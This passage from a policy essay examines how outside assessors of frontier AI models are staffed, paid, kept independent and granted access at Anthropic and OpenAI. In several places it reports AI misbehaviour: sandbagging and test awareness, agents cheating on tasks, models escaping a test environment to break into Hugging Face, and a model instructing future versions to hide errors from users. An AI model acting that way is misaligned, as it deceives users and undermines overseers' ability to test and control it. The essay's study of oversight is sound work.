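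Vals AI has grown faster. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had gone from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and had announced a $40 million funding round in August. Vals AI is a for-profit start-up whose tests help businesses compare models, which gives investors a reason to fund its growth that they would not have with a test for sabotage.

Apollo's growth may add less capacity for assessments. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it had three people in a new San Francisco office, wanted at least ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open an office in Washington. But its team studying scheming had made evaluations its second priority, behind basic research on how scheming arises. Another team was building Watcher, a product companies use to control AI coding agents, and a third worked on policy. An organisation can therefore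 double its staff without having much more time to test other developers' models.

These figures do not add up to the size of the field. They leave out the government institutes, Accenture and several smaller groups, and they count office managers along with testers. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) is one effort to survey auditors, but it covers algorithmic auditing in general, not frontier AI. It found that audits were so poorly defined that it was hard to verify whether a product had been audited. This also makes auditors hard to count, since the total depends on what qualifies as an audit. California has passed a law to create a state registry of AI auditors. The registry would be much more useful to a developer if it separated people who can test a frontier model for scheming from those who check hiring software for bias.

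### What an assessor has to know

An assessor needs to be good at elicitation, which has become harder as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Meta's Muse Spark showed more awareness of being in an evaluation than any other model Apollo had observed. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do.

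High scores can also mislead. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes AI agents that routinely cheated or broke rules on hard tasks to finish them, or to appear to. An assessor can't detect this from the final score, and has to read the record of what the agent did and notice, for example, that it found the answer in a hidden file. This takes patience and a fair knowledge of software.

The assessor must also know the subject. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines for policymakers call for experts in subjects including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. They also call for auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies. Nobody knows all these subjects well. A psychologist who can judge whether a chatbot makes a depressed teenager worse usually cannot tell whether the same model could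 help someone attack a power station. A broad assessment therefore needs a large team or several organisations working together, plus somebody who understands enough of each subject to see where the findings conflict.

Statistics matter most when a test finds nothing. Suppose an assessor gives a model 100 chances to sabotage a user's work, and it never does. The true rate of sabotage could still be about 3%, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of runs gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the developer's staff use the model 10,000 times a day, a 3% rate would mean about 300 acts of sabotage daily. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the assessor would need about 3,000 runs without sabotage, and even these would prove little if the model could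 tell that it was in a test.

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, said that many evaluations fail to measure how much a model's responses vary, or how often it writes software with security holes. He blamed a "performance-only view of the world". Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has an interest in finding fault with other people's tests, but the faults he names are real.

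Testing has become dangerous enough that assessors must also know how to contain a model. OpenAI (2026) reported that models at two outside testing partners had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. It attributed this to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. Some cyber evaluations use models with lowered safeguards. An assessor who is skilled at drawing out a model's hacking abilities but careless about its internet connection could cause the kind of harm the test was meant to prevent.

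Finally, the assessor has to protect its systems from attackers. METR (2026) describes a sustained attack on its systems that began in early May 2026. It had received a warning that the hackers seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried login details and attempted to trick staff into giving them access. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. In a separate incident that year, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

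A research group of a few dozen people would rather spend its time on research than on defending itself against hackers. OpenAI plans to give its four assessors a secure place to work on OpenAI's premises. This saves the assessors some of the cost of security, but they can't take away copies of the work they do there.

### Why the combination is rare

Most of these skills are in demand elsewhere, especially at AI developers. Someone who can get a model to perform at its best and spot when it is cheating would be just as useful to a company training the next model. METR's job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard, but Barnes said METR still struggled to hire enough researchers. She described the problem as a shortage of talent, not money.

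Many assessors learned the work at a developer. Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. They are probably right about the skills, but each move takes an expert from the developer, so it strengthens outside scrutiny without increasing the number of people who understand the problem. These moves also raise awkward questions about assessors' independence.

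In the spring of 2026, METR also hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, made some of its best infrastructure contractors permanent and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. These seem sensible sources, but none provides fully qualified assessors. Someone with a new doctorate in machine learning may never have handled confidential company records, and a contractor who built the testing software may not know which results should concern a virologist.

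Assessors have to learn many of their skills on the job, with few chances to practise. A financial auditor can practise on the accounts of many ordinary companies before auditing a bank. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and giving a trainee a place on an assessment may mean leaving out someone more experienced.

Assessors' training also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) says that even its expanded set of tasks for measuring how long models can work on their own was nearly too easy for the newest models, and that METR needed to design longer ones. An assessor who learned to test the models of early 2025 would have had to relearn a good part of the job by the end of 2026, whereas what a trainee accountant learns about checking an invoice will still be useful in ten years.

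The need for security clearances further limits who can do some assessments. Some information about weapons is secret, and assessors need a clearance to use it when judging a model's answers. Getting one usually takes months, and governments often limit clearances to their own citizens. Apollo offers to sponsor visas for its San Francisco office, which helps it recruit from abroad, but those recruits may find it difficult to get an American clearance. This doesn't matter for most work, but it matters a lot when testing whether a model knows information that a government has tried to keep secret.

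### How many people would it take?

The pilot that Apollo Research announced in November 2026 allows a rough estimate of the labour involved. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if all of them work on it full time. They will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developer's controls. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

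Six companies signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. As an illustration, not a forecast, if all six hosted the same exercise at the same time, it would take 36 people and 144 person-months. Those 36 people would outnumber METR's entire staff at the time of the Business Insider interview.

Evaluations would also need to be repeated. Irwin reports that a bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If each were as large as Apollo's pilot, the 36 people would be occupied year-round, spending 432 person-months a year on one set of questions. Adding teams of the same size for biology and hacking would bring the total to 108 people, still without examining privacy, mental health or whether the company had kept its promises.

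The estimate could easily be too high. Although Apollo already knows OpenAI's models, much of what it learns in the pilot should make the next assessment quicker. Teams could share software, and a signatory with less advanced models might not need six people. Some useful assessments also take much less work. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research ran a similar test at OpenAI. If two people spent three weeks on such a test at each of the six companies, the total would be 36 person-weeks, or about eight person-months.

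It could also be too low, since it leaves out the months spent negotiating access, designing tests and training replacements. The team size doesn't seem to be unique to Apollo, since Irwin reports an October announcement that six METR staff would also get access close to an employee's. There seem to be enough people available now for small checks of all six developers, but not for repeated deep assessments on several subjects.

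### Whether supply can grow quickly

An optimist would reply that 36 people, or even 108, is very few for an industry this rich. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital" into the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks money is the problem "to a degree", because assessors need a business model that can support them.

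METR's experience suggests that money alone won't secure enough qualified assessors. Paying all 36 people in the estimate METR's highest advertised salary would cost about $18 million a year, roughly a quarter of the commitments METR raised in six months. Computing and other costs would add to that, but the field could probably fund a team of that size. Barnes's difficulty was finding the people. Venkatasubramanian's point still holds for smaller groups that lack METR's donors, and for any assessor that wants to plan five years ahead. The money would probably do the most good if it paid for training places, though the results would take a few years to show.

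Large consultancies may be able to move faster. Anthropic has already brought in staff from Accenture's Faculty. Accenture employs hundreds of thousands of people, and a defence contractor such as Booz Allen presumably has many employees with security clearances. Such firms know how to interview employees, sample records and keep a client's secrets. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which AI companies are measured against their own promises, and an experienced auditor would find much of that work familiar.

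The large firms would find it much harder to expand into tests for scheming or loss of control. A consultancy usually grows by giving new employees a written procedure and having someone senior check their work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make the kind of standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. If she is right, the firms have no such procedure to give new employees. Even for ordinary business uses of AI, auditing skills are "emerging and scarce", according to Thomson Reuters' *Auditing AI transparency*, so the firms don't have a reserve of experts.

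It would make sense for consultancies to take on records, security and compliance, freeing the specialists to test models. This would add capacity, provided that nobody presented a compliance check as evidence that a model was safe.

Automated testing can also help. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. A small group no longer has to build such a system before it can start work. Assessors also already depend on AI agents to read far more material than people can.

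In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators spent a total of six days on site for METR's investigation of the attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much to read that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

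Three investigators could hardly have covered an attack involving hundreds of AI systems without the agents, which let them examine far more of the evidence. But they had to decide which of the agents' conclusions to believe. Better models will make fewer mistakes and need less checking, but the mistakes that remain will probably be the hardest to notice. Assessors have particular reason to be careful when the tool may share the faults of the model it is checking. For now, automation makes experts more productive but helps a team without an expert much less.

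Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill to address the shortage of private assessors, under which the government would do part of the work until there are enough of them. The government would have to recruit many of its testers from the same small community, so the plan would help most if those testers spent some time training others.

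## Paying assessors and keeping them independent

Even a skilled assessor is of little use if it can't risk reporting bad news. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who works on AI legislation in California, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. She named no one, so her account is hard to check, but METR has described a milder form of the same pressure in its own work.

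### How assessors come to depend on developers

Fees are the most obvious source of dependence. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small and could come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer. They add that in financial auditing, such incentives have biased findings in favour of the client's management.

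Even a fixed fee leaves an assessor with a financial reason to go easy on the developer. Suppose a ten-person group charges $500,000 to test a model and hopes to test the developer's next three models at the same price. The developer owes the first fee whatever the group finds, but a harsh report could cost the group $1.5 million in later work.

Assessors that charge nothing can still depend on a developer for free use of its models. METR's account of its funding says it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers bill customers) for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that withdrew them would make much of METR's other work more expensive too. METR acknowledged in a report quoted by NPR that free computing and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

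Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than free tokens, because only the developer can provide it. METR lists 22 assessments on its website and marks 19 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If a developer doesn't make a model available to download, an assessor needs the developer's permission to do more with it than an ordinary customer could.

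Owning shares in a developer creates another conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors will have come from AI companies, and that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. If they find a serious fault in their former employer's model, they may lower the value of their own shares. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. This is a good rule, but in such a small field it may exclude the person who knows the system best.

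Staff also move from assessors to developers, and an assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it favourably. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

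Large firms may have other business with the developers they assess. Accenture, whose staff work as embedded assessors at Anthropic, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release about the assessment.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic linked to the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and claims that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies. A commenter objected that this was guilt by association and that critics should point to particular decisions, but thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism. This distinction seems sensible, because a shared office proves little about a report, whereas a decision to leave something out can affect what readers learn from it.

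### What working relationships changed in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In a footnote to the summary, METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgements during it.

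METR let any company leave without public notice at any point before that company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left because it disliked the findings. METR also set a "relatively high bar" for objecting when companies wanted to remove information. Some of the removed details supported its main claims, but METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might have found useful.

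METR admits in the footnote that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. A reader who commented on the summary took this to mean that METR had kept quiet to preserve its relationships. METR said that each such claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Careful authors often drop weak claims, but METR gives this example in its paragraph on working relationships, so those relationships probably influenced some close decisions. METR does not say whether it also dropped equally weak claims that flattered the companies.

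METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It found that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very robust. The companies also had no right to approve the public report. The pressure therefore seems to have affected the detail more than the main finding. It had this effect even though METR takes no payment for assessments, which suggests that changing who pays can solve only part of the problem.

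### Four ways to pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. Developers have the money, and an assessor with paying clients can hire people without waiting for a donor. Apollo defends this arrangement in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay. It says it will generally ask for a market fee until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.

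These rules make it harder to buy a favourable result, but the developer can still hire somebody else next time. Apollo has more reason than most to worry about this, since three-quarters of the evaluations it lists concern OpenAI's models. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect a loss of impartiality in a "pay-for-play business", and he wants accreditors to check that auditors follow the rules. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that sustained relationships help everyone to keep up with emerging risks. Both views have some truth, because an assessor who returns every year knows the systems better but also has more to lose by displeasing the developer.

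Assessors funded by philanthropy don't have to charge the companies they assess. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research. But donors can lose interest or have their own agendas, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money too unpredictable and too limited to support a large field. Relying on philanthropy also means charities cover a safety cost for some very rich companies.

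A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding for frontier AI evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same outside organisations appear repeatedly, and in some cases a developer helps fund an organisation that evaluates its models. The paper can cover only disclosed relationships, so there may be more conflicts than it shows.

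In a pooled system, developers pay into a fund, and the fund chooses and pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05% of what a company invests in general-purpose AI, or $50 million on an investment of $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to contribute as well. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of a pool.

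A pool stops a developer from punishing a harsh assessor by withholding the next fee. The developer could still threaten to leave a voluntary fund, or lobby for managers who choose lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the developers' own industry body a lot of influence at the start. Rotating assessors would also be difficult while so few organisations can do the work.

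The state can also pay, and to some extent already does. The British AI Security Institute carries out its own assessments and helps fund METR, while the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the University of Oxford, describes four approaches to the related task of developing the tests: governments can do the work themselves, share it with contractors, support third parties through grants, or leave it to AI companies.

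A publicly funded assessor doesn't depend on the developer for money, and a government institute can use secret information. But a government that wants its country's companies to win may not welcome bad news about them. A new administration could also close an institute or change its priorities.

For routine assessments, a pool funded by compulsory contributions and run by managers the developers can't remove looks like the best of the four options. A government institute could then concentrate on tests that require secret information. But neither a fund nor a foundation can make a company open its systems to assessors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

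### A market of licensed assessors

Some reformers would keep private assessors and have the government license them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their model, the government decides what regulation should achieve, such as public confidence in road safety, and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. The regulators work out the technical requirements and compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate, while the government checks whether they achieve its goals.

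In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the licence is supposed to guarantee that private regulators achieve those goals, so they do not want regulators to compete on how well they do so. They want competition to attract money and talent to the search for better ways of regulating. A regulator that found a faster way to detect a dangerous ability, for example, could win customers without lowering the standard.

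Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no money from corporations, proposes a similar system of "independent verification organisations". In Scholl's account, the government would set safety outcomes and license the organisations. Developers that chose to join would need a certificate from one of the organisations and would receive partial protection from certain kinds of legal liability. An organisation that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. California passed a law on such organisations in 2026. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that such a system would "insulate the facts" about an AI's safety from political decisions about what to do with them.

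Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, whereas Fathom's organisations could only refuse or withdraw a certificate, and would lose a customer by doing so.

Scholl's main objection draws on credit rating before 2008, when banks could take their packages of loans to whichever agency was most generous. The agencies had government certification, as Fathom's organisations would, but Scholl argues that they still acted in their own interest. Being strict would have lost them customers at once, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten their survival. He adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

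Customers may not demand stricter assessments. If most of the harm from an AI service would fall on other people, its buyers may prefer new features to safety checks. Someone buying a building, by contrast, wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building.

Scholl also considers assigning assessors at random, which was part of the solution discussed for the rating agencies. He thinks this would stop developers from shopping around but also end the competition that is supposed to improve the science.

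The best reply is that clients chose their rating agency and nobody checked the agencies' work in time, and a licensing system could change both. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for rules on independence, accreditation of assessors, and clear liability when an approved system causes harm. The licensing body could assign assessors at random and still keep them competing to be thorough, by giving more work to those that find the most faults. This answers Scholl's point about randomisation, but it removes the developer's right to choose an assessor, which is a large part of what makes the original proposal a market.

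### When the harm is rare and late

Both Fathom's plan and Hadfield and Clark's model rely on the government to judge assessors by outcomes, which works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a careful assessor's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless assessor's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful assessor has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careless one about 82%. The government would most likely see two clean records.

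An assessor could also profit from carelessness. Suppose carelessness brings in an extra $5 million a year but raises the assessor's yearly risk of losing its licence by one percentage point. If losing the licence would cost $50 million, the added risk costs the assessor an average of $500,000 a year, a tenth of what it gains. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to remove the temptation, and a small firm can't pay that. Insurance might help, because an insurer would have its own reasons to check the assessor's work. But Fathom concedes that insurers have little basis for covering such work until the law settles who is liable.

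AI assessments are harder to check against outcomes than credit ratings are. Some home loans fail every year, so a rating agency can compare its ratings with what happened to earlier borrowers. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Less serious incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provide some evidence about those who assessed the models involved, but probably not enough to rank the assessors.

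The comparison with credit rating is weaker if the licensing body checks the work directly. It could repeat a sample of assessments while the model is still available, and it could give assessors models with planted faults. If a careful assessor finds 90% of such faults and a careless one finds 50%, then out of 20 the careful one would find about 18 and the careless one about 10. The difference would show within months, before anyone came to harm. But assessors might work harder when they suspect a check, and the licensing body can only plant kinds of fault that someone has already thought of.

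Scholl's objection is therefore convincing against a voluntary market where developers choose their assessors and the government waits for bad outcomes before acting. But he goes too far in saying that such an approach will "never" be sensible if the main goal is safety. A compulsory system with assigned assessors and regular checks could avoid much of what went wrong with credit ratings. It would still need a licensing body skilled enough to catch bad work, which would be hard to staff from such a small field.

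### The conditions in the September 2026 letter

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and assessors signed a letter in favour of standards for independent assessors. Among them were a whistleblower from OpenAI and the head of a United Nations scientific panel. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged advanced AI companies to meet four conditions:

- Companies should rely on assessors who keep full editorial control over their work.
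- Those assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest in a meaningful way and take steps to reduce them.
- Companies should give access to several assessment groups.
- Every group should have the same level of access as the company's own safety employees.

The conditions overlap with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, and the two may be the same letter at different stages of collecting signatures. If Accenture's other work with Anthropic is large enough to count as significant, it would seem to break the Forum's rule against other significant business with the developer.

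An assessor with editorial control can prevent a developer from rewriting its report, but it can still soften the text without being asked. METR had final say over its risk report and still made allowances for its relationships with the companies. It disclosed those allowances in a footnote, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

The conditions on access may do more to reduce assessors' fear of not being invited back. If several groups examine the same developer, a group that leaves out a serious problem risks embarrassment when another reports it. Giving every group the same access also prevents the developer from rewarding the friendliest one with more. But the developer could choose only friendly groups unless someone else selects them.

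OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November 2026 meet the condition that there be several groups, but apparently not the condition that they have equal access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that time and access differ greatly among the four. In many cases, OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams. A developer may have good security reasons to vet people who will see its secrets, but vetting would also let it keep out a researcher whose last report it disliked.

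## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and publication

Before an assessor can start work inside a developer, the two must agree on which models the assessor may test, which records it may read, which staff it may talk to and how long the work will last. They must also agree on who may publish the results and what the developer may remove from them beforehand. Developers used to keep most of these terms confidential. In October and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their assessors made many of them public, so outsiders can now compare them.

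### Short tests of a nearly finished model

Until recently, outside assessors often received only the final checkpoint of a model (the last copy saved during training), shortly before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. METR complained in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, and it thought that more effort might have brought higher scores. Readers of such a test can't tell how much of a low score is due to the lack of time rather than the model.

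Developers also decided much of what the public learned from outside assessments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it reported outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Sometimes assessors couldn't check the released version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The British AI Security Institute was unable to test the final configuration properly, so the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence that the fix worked.

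By June 2026, assessors' access to models had improved more than their right to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

Some dangers arise before a model is finished, so even generous access to the finished model comes too late to catch them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company months before its release, and the amount of harm may depend on whether the company monitors all uses of the model.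 Apollo therefore wanted assessors to work inside developers with employee-level access.

### METR's conditions and Anthropic's three tiers

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. METR also said in October that assessors should ideally be able to use a developer's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would. Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

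Reuters reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

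Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe and dispute these redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only assessor in the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier will see less but, like METR, can publish without approval and challenge redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

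A statement that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic could therefore refer to work done on very different terms. If a review from the lowest tier never appears, readers won't know whether the assessor found nothing of interest or Anthropic refused permission. Developers have the most reason to check a text before publication when it covers biology, but a right to remove dangerous details would be enough for that, without a veto over the whole report.

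Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The arrangement is weaker than bank inspection in that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspector. However, METR is better placed to publish its findings, since bank inspectors' reports usually stay confidential.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring in outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has largely kept that pledge with METR, though not yet with its other assessors. Anthropic also comes close to meeting METR's conditions, particularly on publication.

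### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. It gave each of its four assessors a separate task and set the access to suit. Apollo will examine four claims, which OpenAI's announcement lists and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert attempts to undermine their developer's control.
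2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The claims support one another. For example, if the fourth is false, models might have attempted subversion during internal use without anyone noticing, so a clean record is much weaker evidence for the third. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

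METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

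Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests will last six weeks. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known. The details about Transluce come mainly from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and some details about Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

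| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Agreed models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
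| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk openly | People whom OpenAI authorises | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

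### Models, records and time

Access to earlier checkpoints is one of the most useful parts of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor who saw only the finished model might not have discovered this. Apollo will be able to question models at intermediate stages and read the available reasoning and rewards from training runs.

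OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is embarrassing. That promise will be hard to enforce, since a document can be both embarrassing and contain a trade secret.

METR's access at OpenAI includes the right to sample checkpoints, records of the model's actions and the results of monitoring. The value of this right depends on who chooses the sample. If one record in 10,000 shows serious misbehaviour, an assessor who reads 1,000 records at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Searching all the records for suspicious patterns would probably work much better, so METR's freedom to design its own searches is valuable, provided OpenAI lets it search widely.

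Assessors can't know in advance everything they will need. Transluce may ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to agree to reasonable requests, and it lets readers see where access was limited.

GovAI recommended in September that embedded assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. An assessment of six weeks or even four months falls well short of that, and OpenAI could change its models or monitoring soon after an assessor leaves. A short pilot is still a sensible way to find out what records exist and which tools work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

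### What employees can tell an assessor

Staff know things that are not in safety documents. Suppose an engineer informally tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish this directly. It can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the system's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

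The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may have misunderstood what happened and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every rumour. But it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its staff know. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something can't tell whether the information was wrong, secret or embarrassing.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly. METR's condition of private interviews would avoid much of the difficulty, as would the "candid and direct one-on-one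 communication" that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for.

### Publishing a report with parts missing

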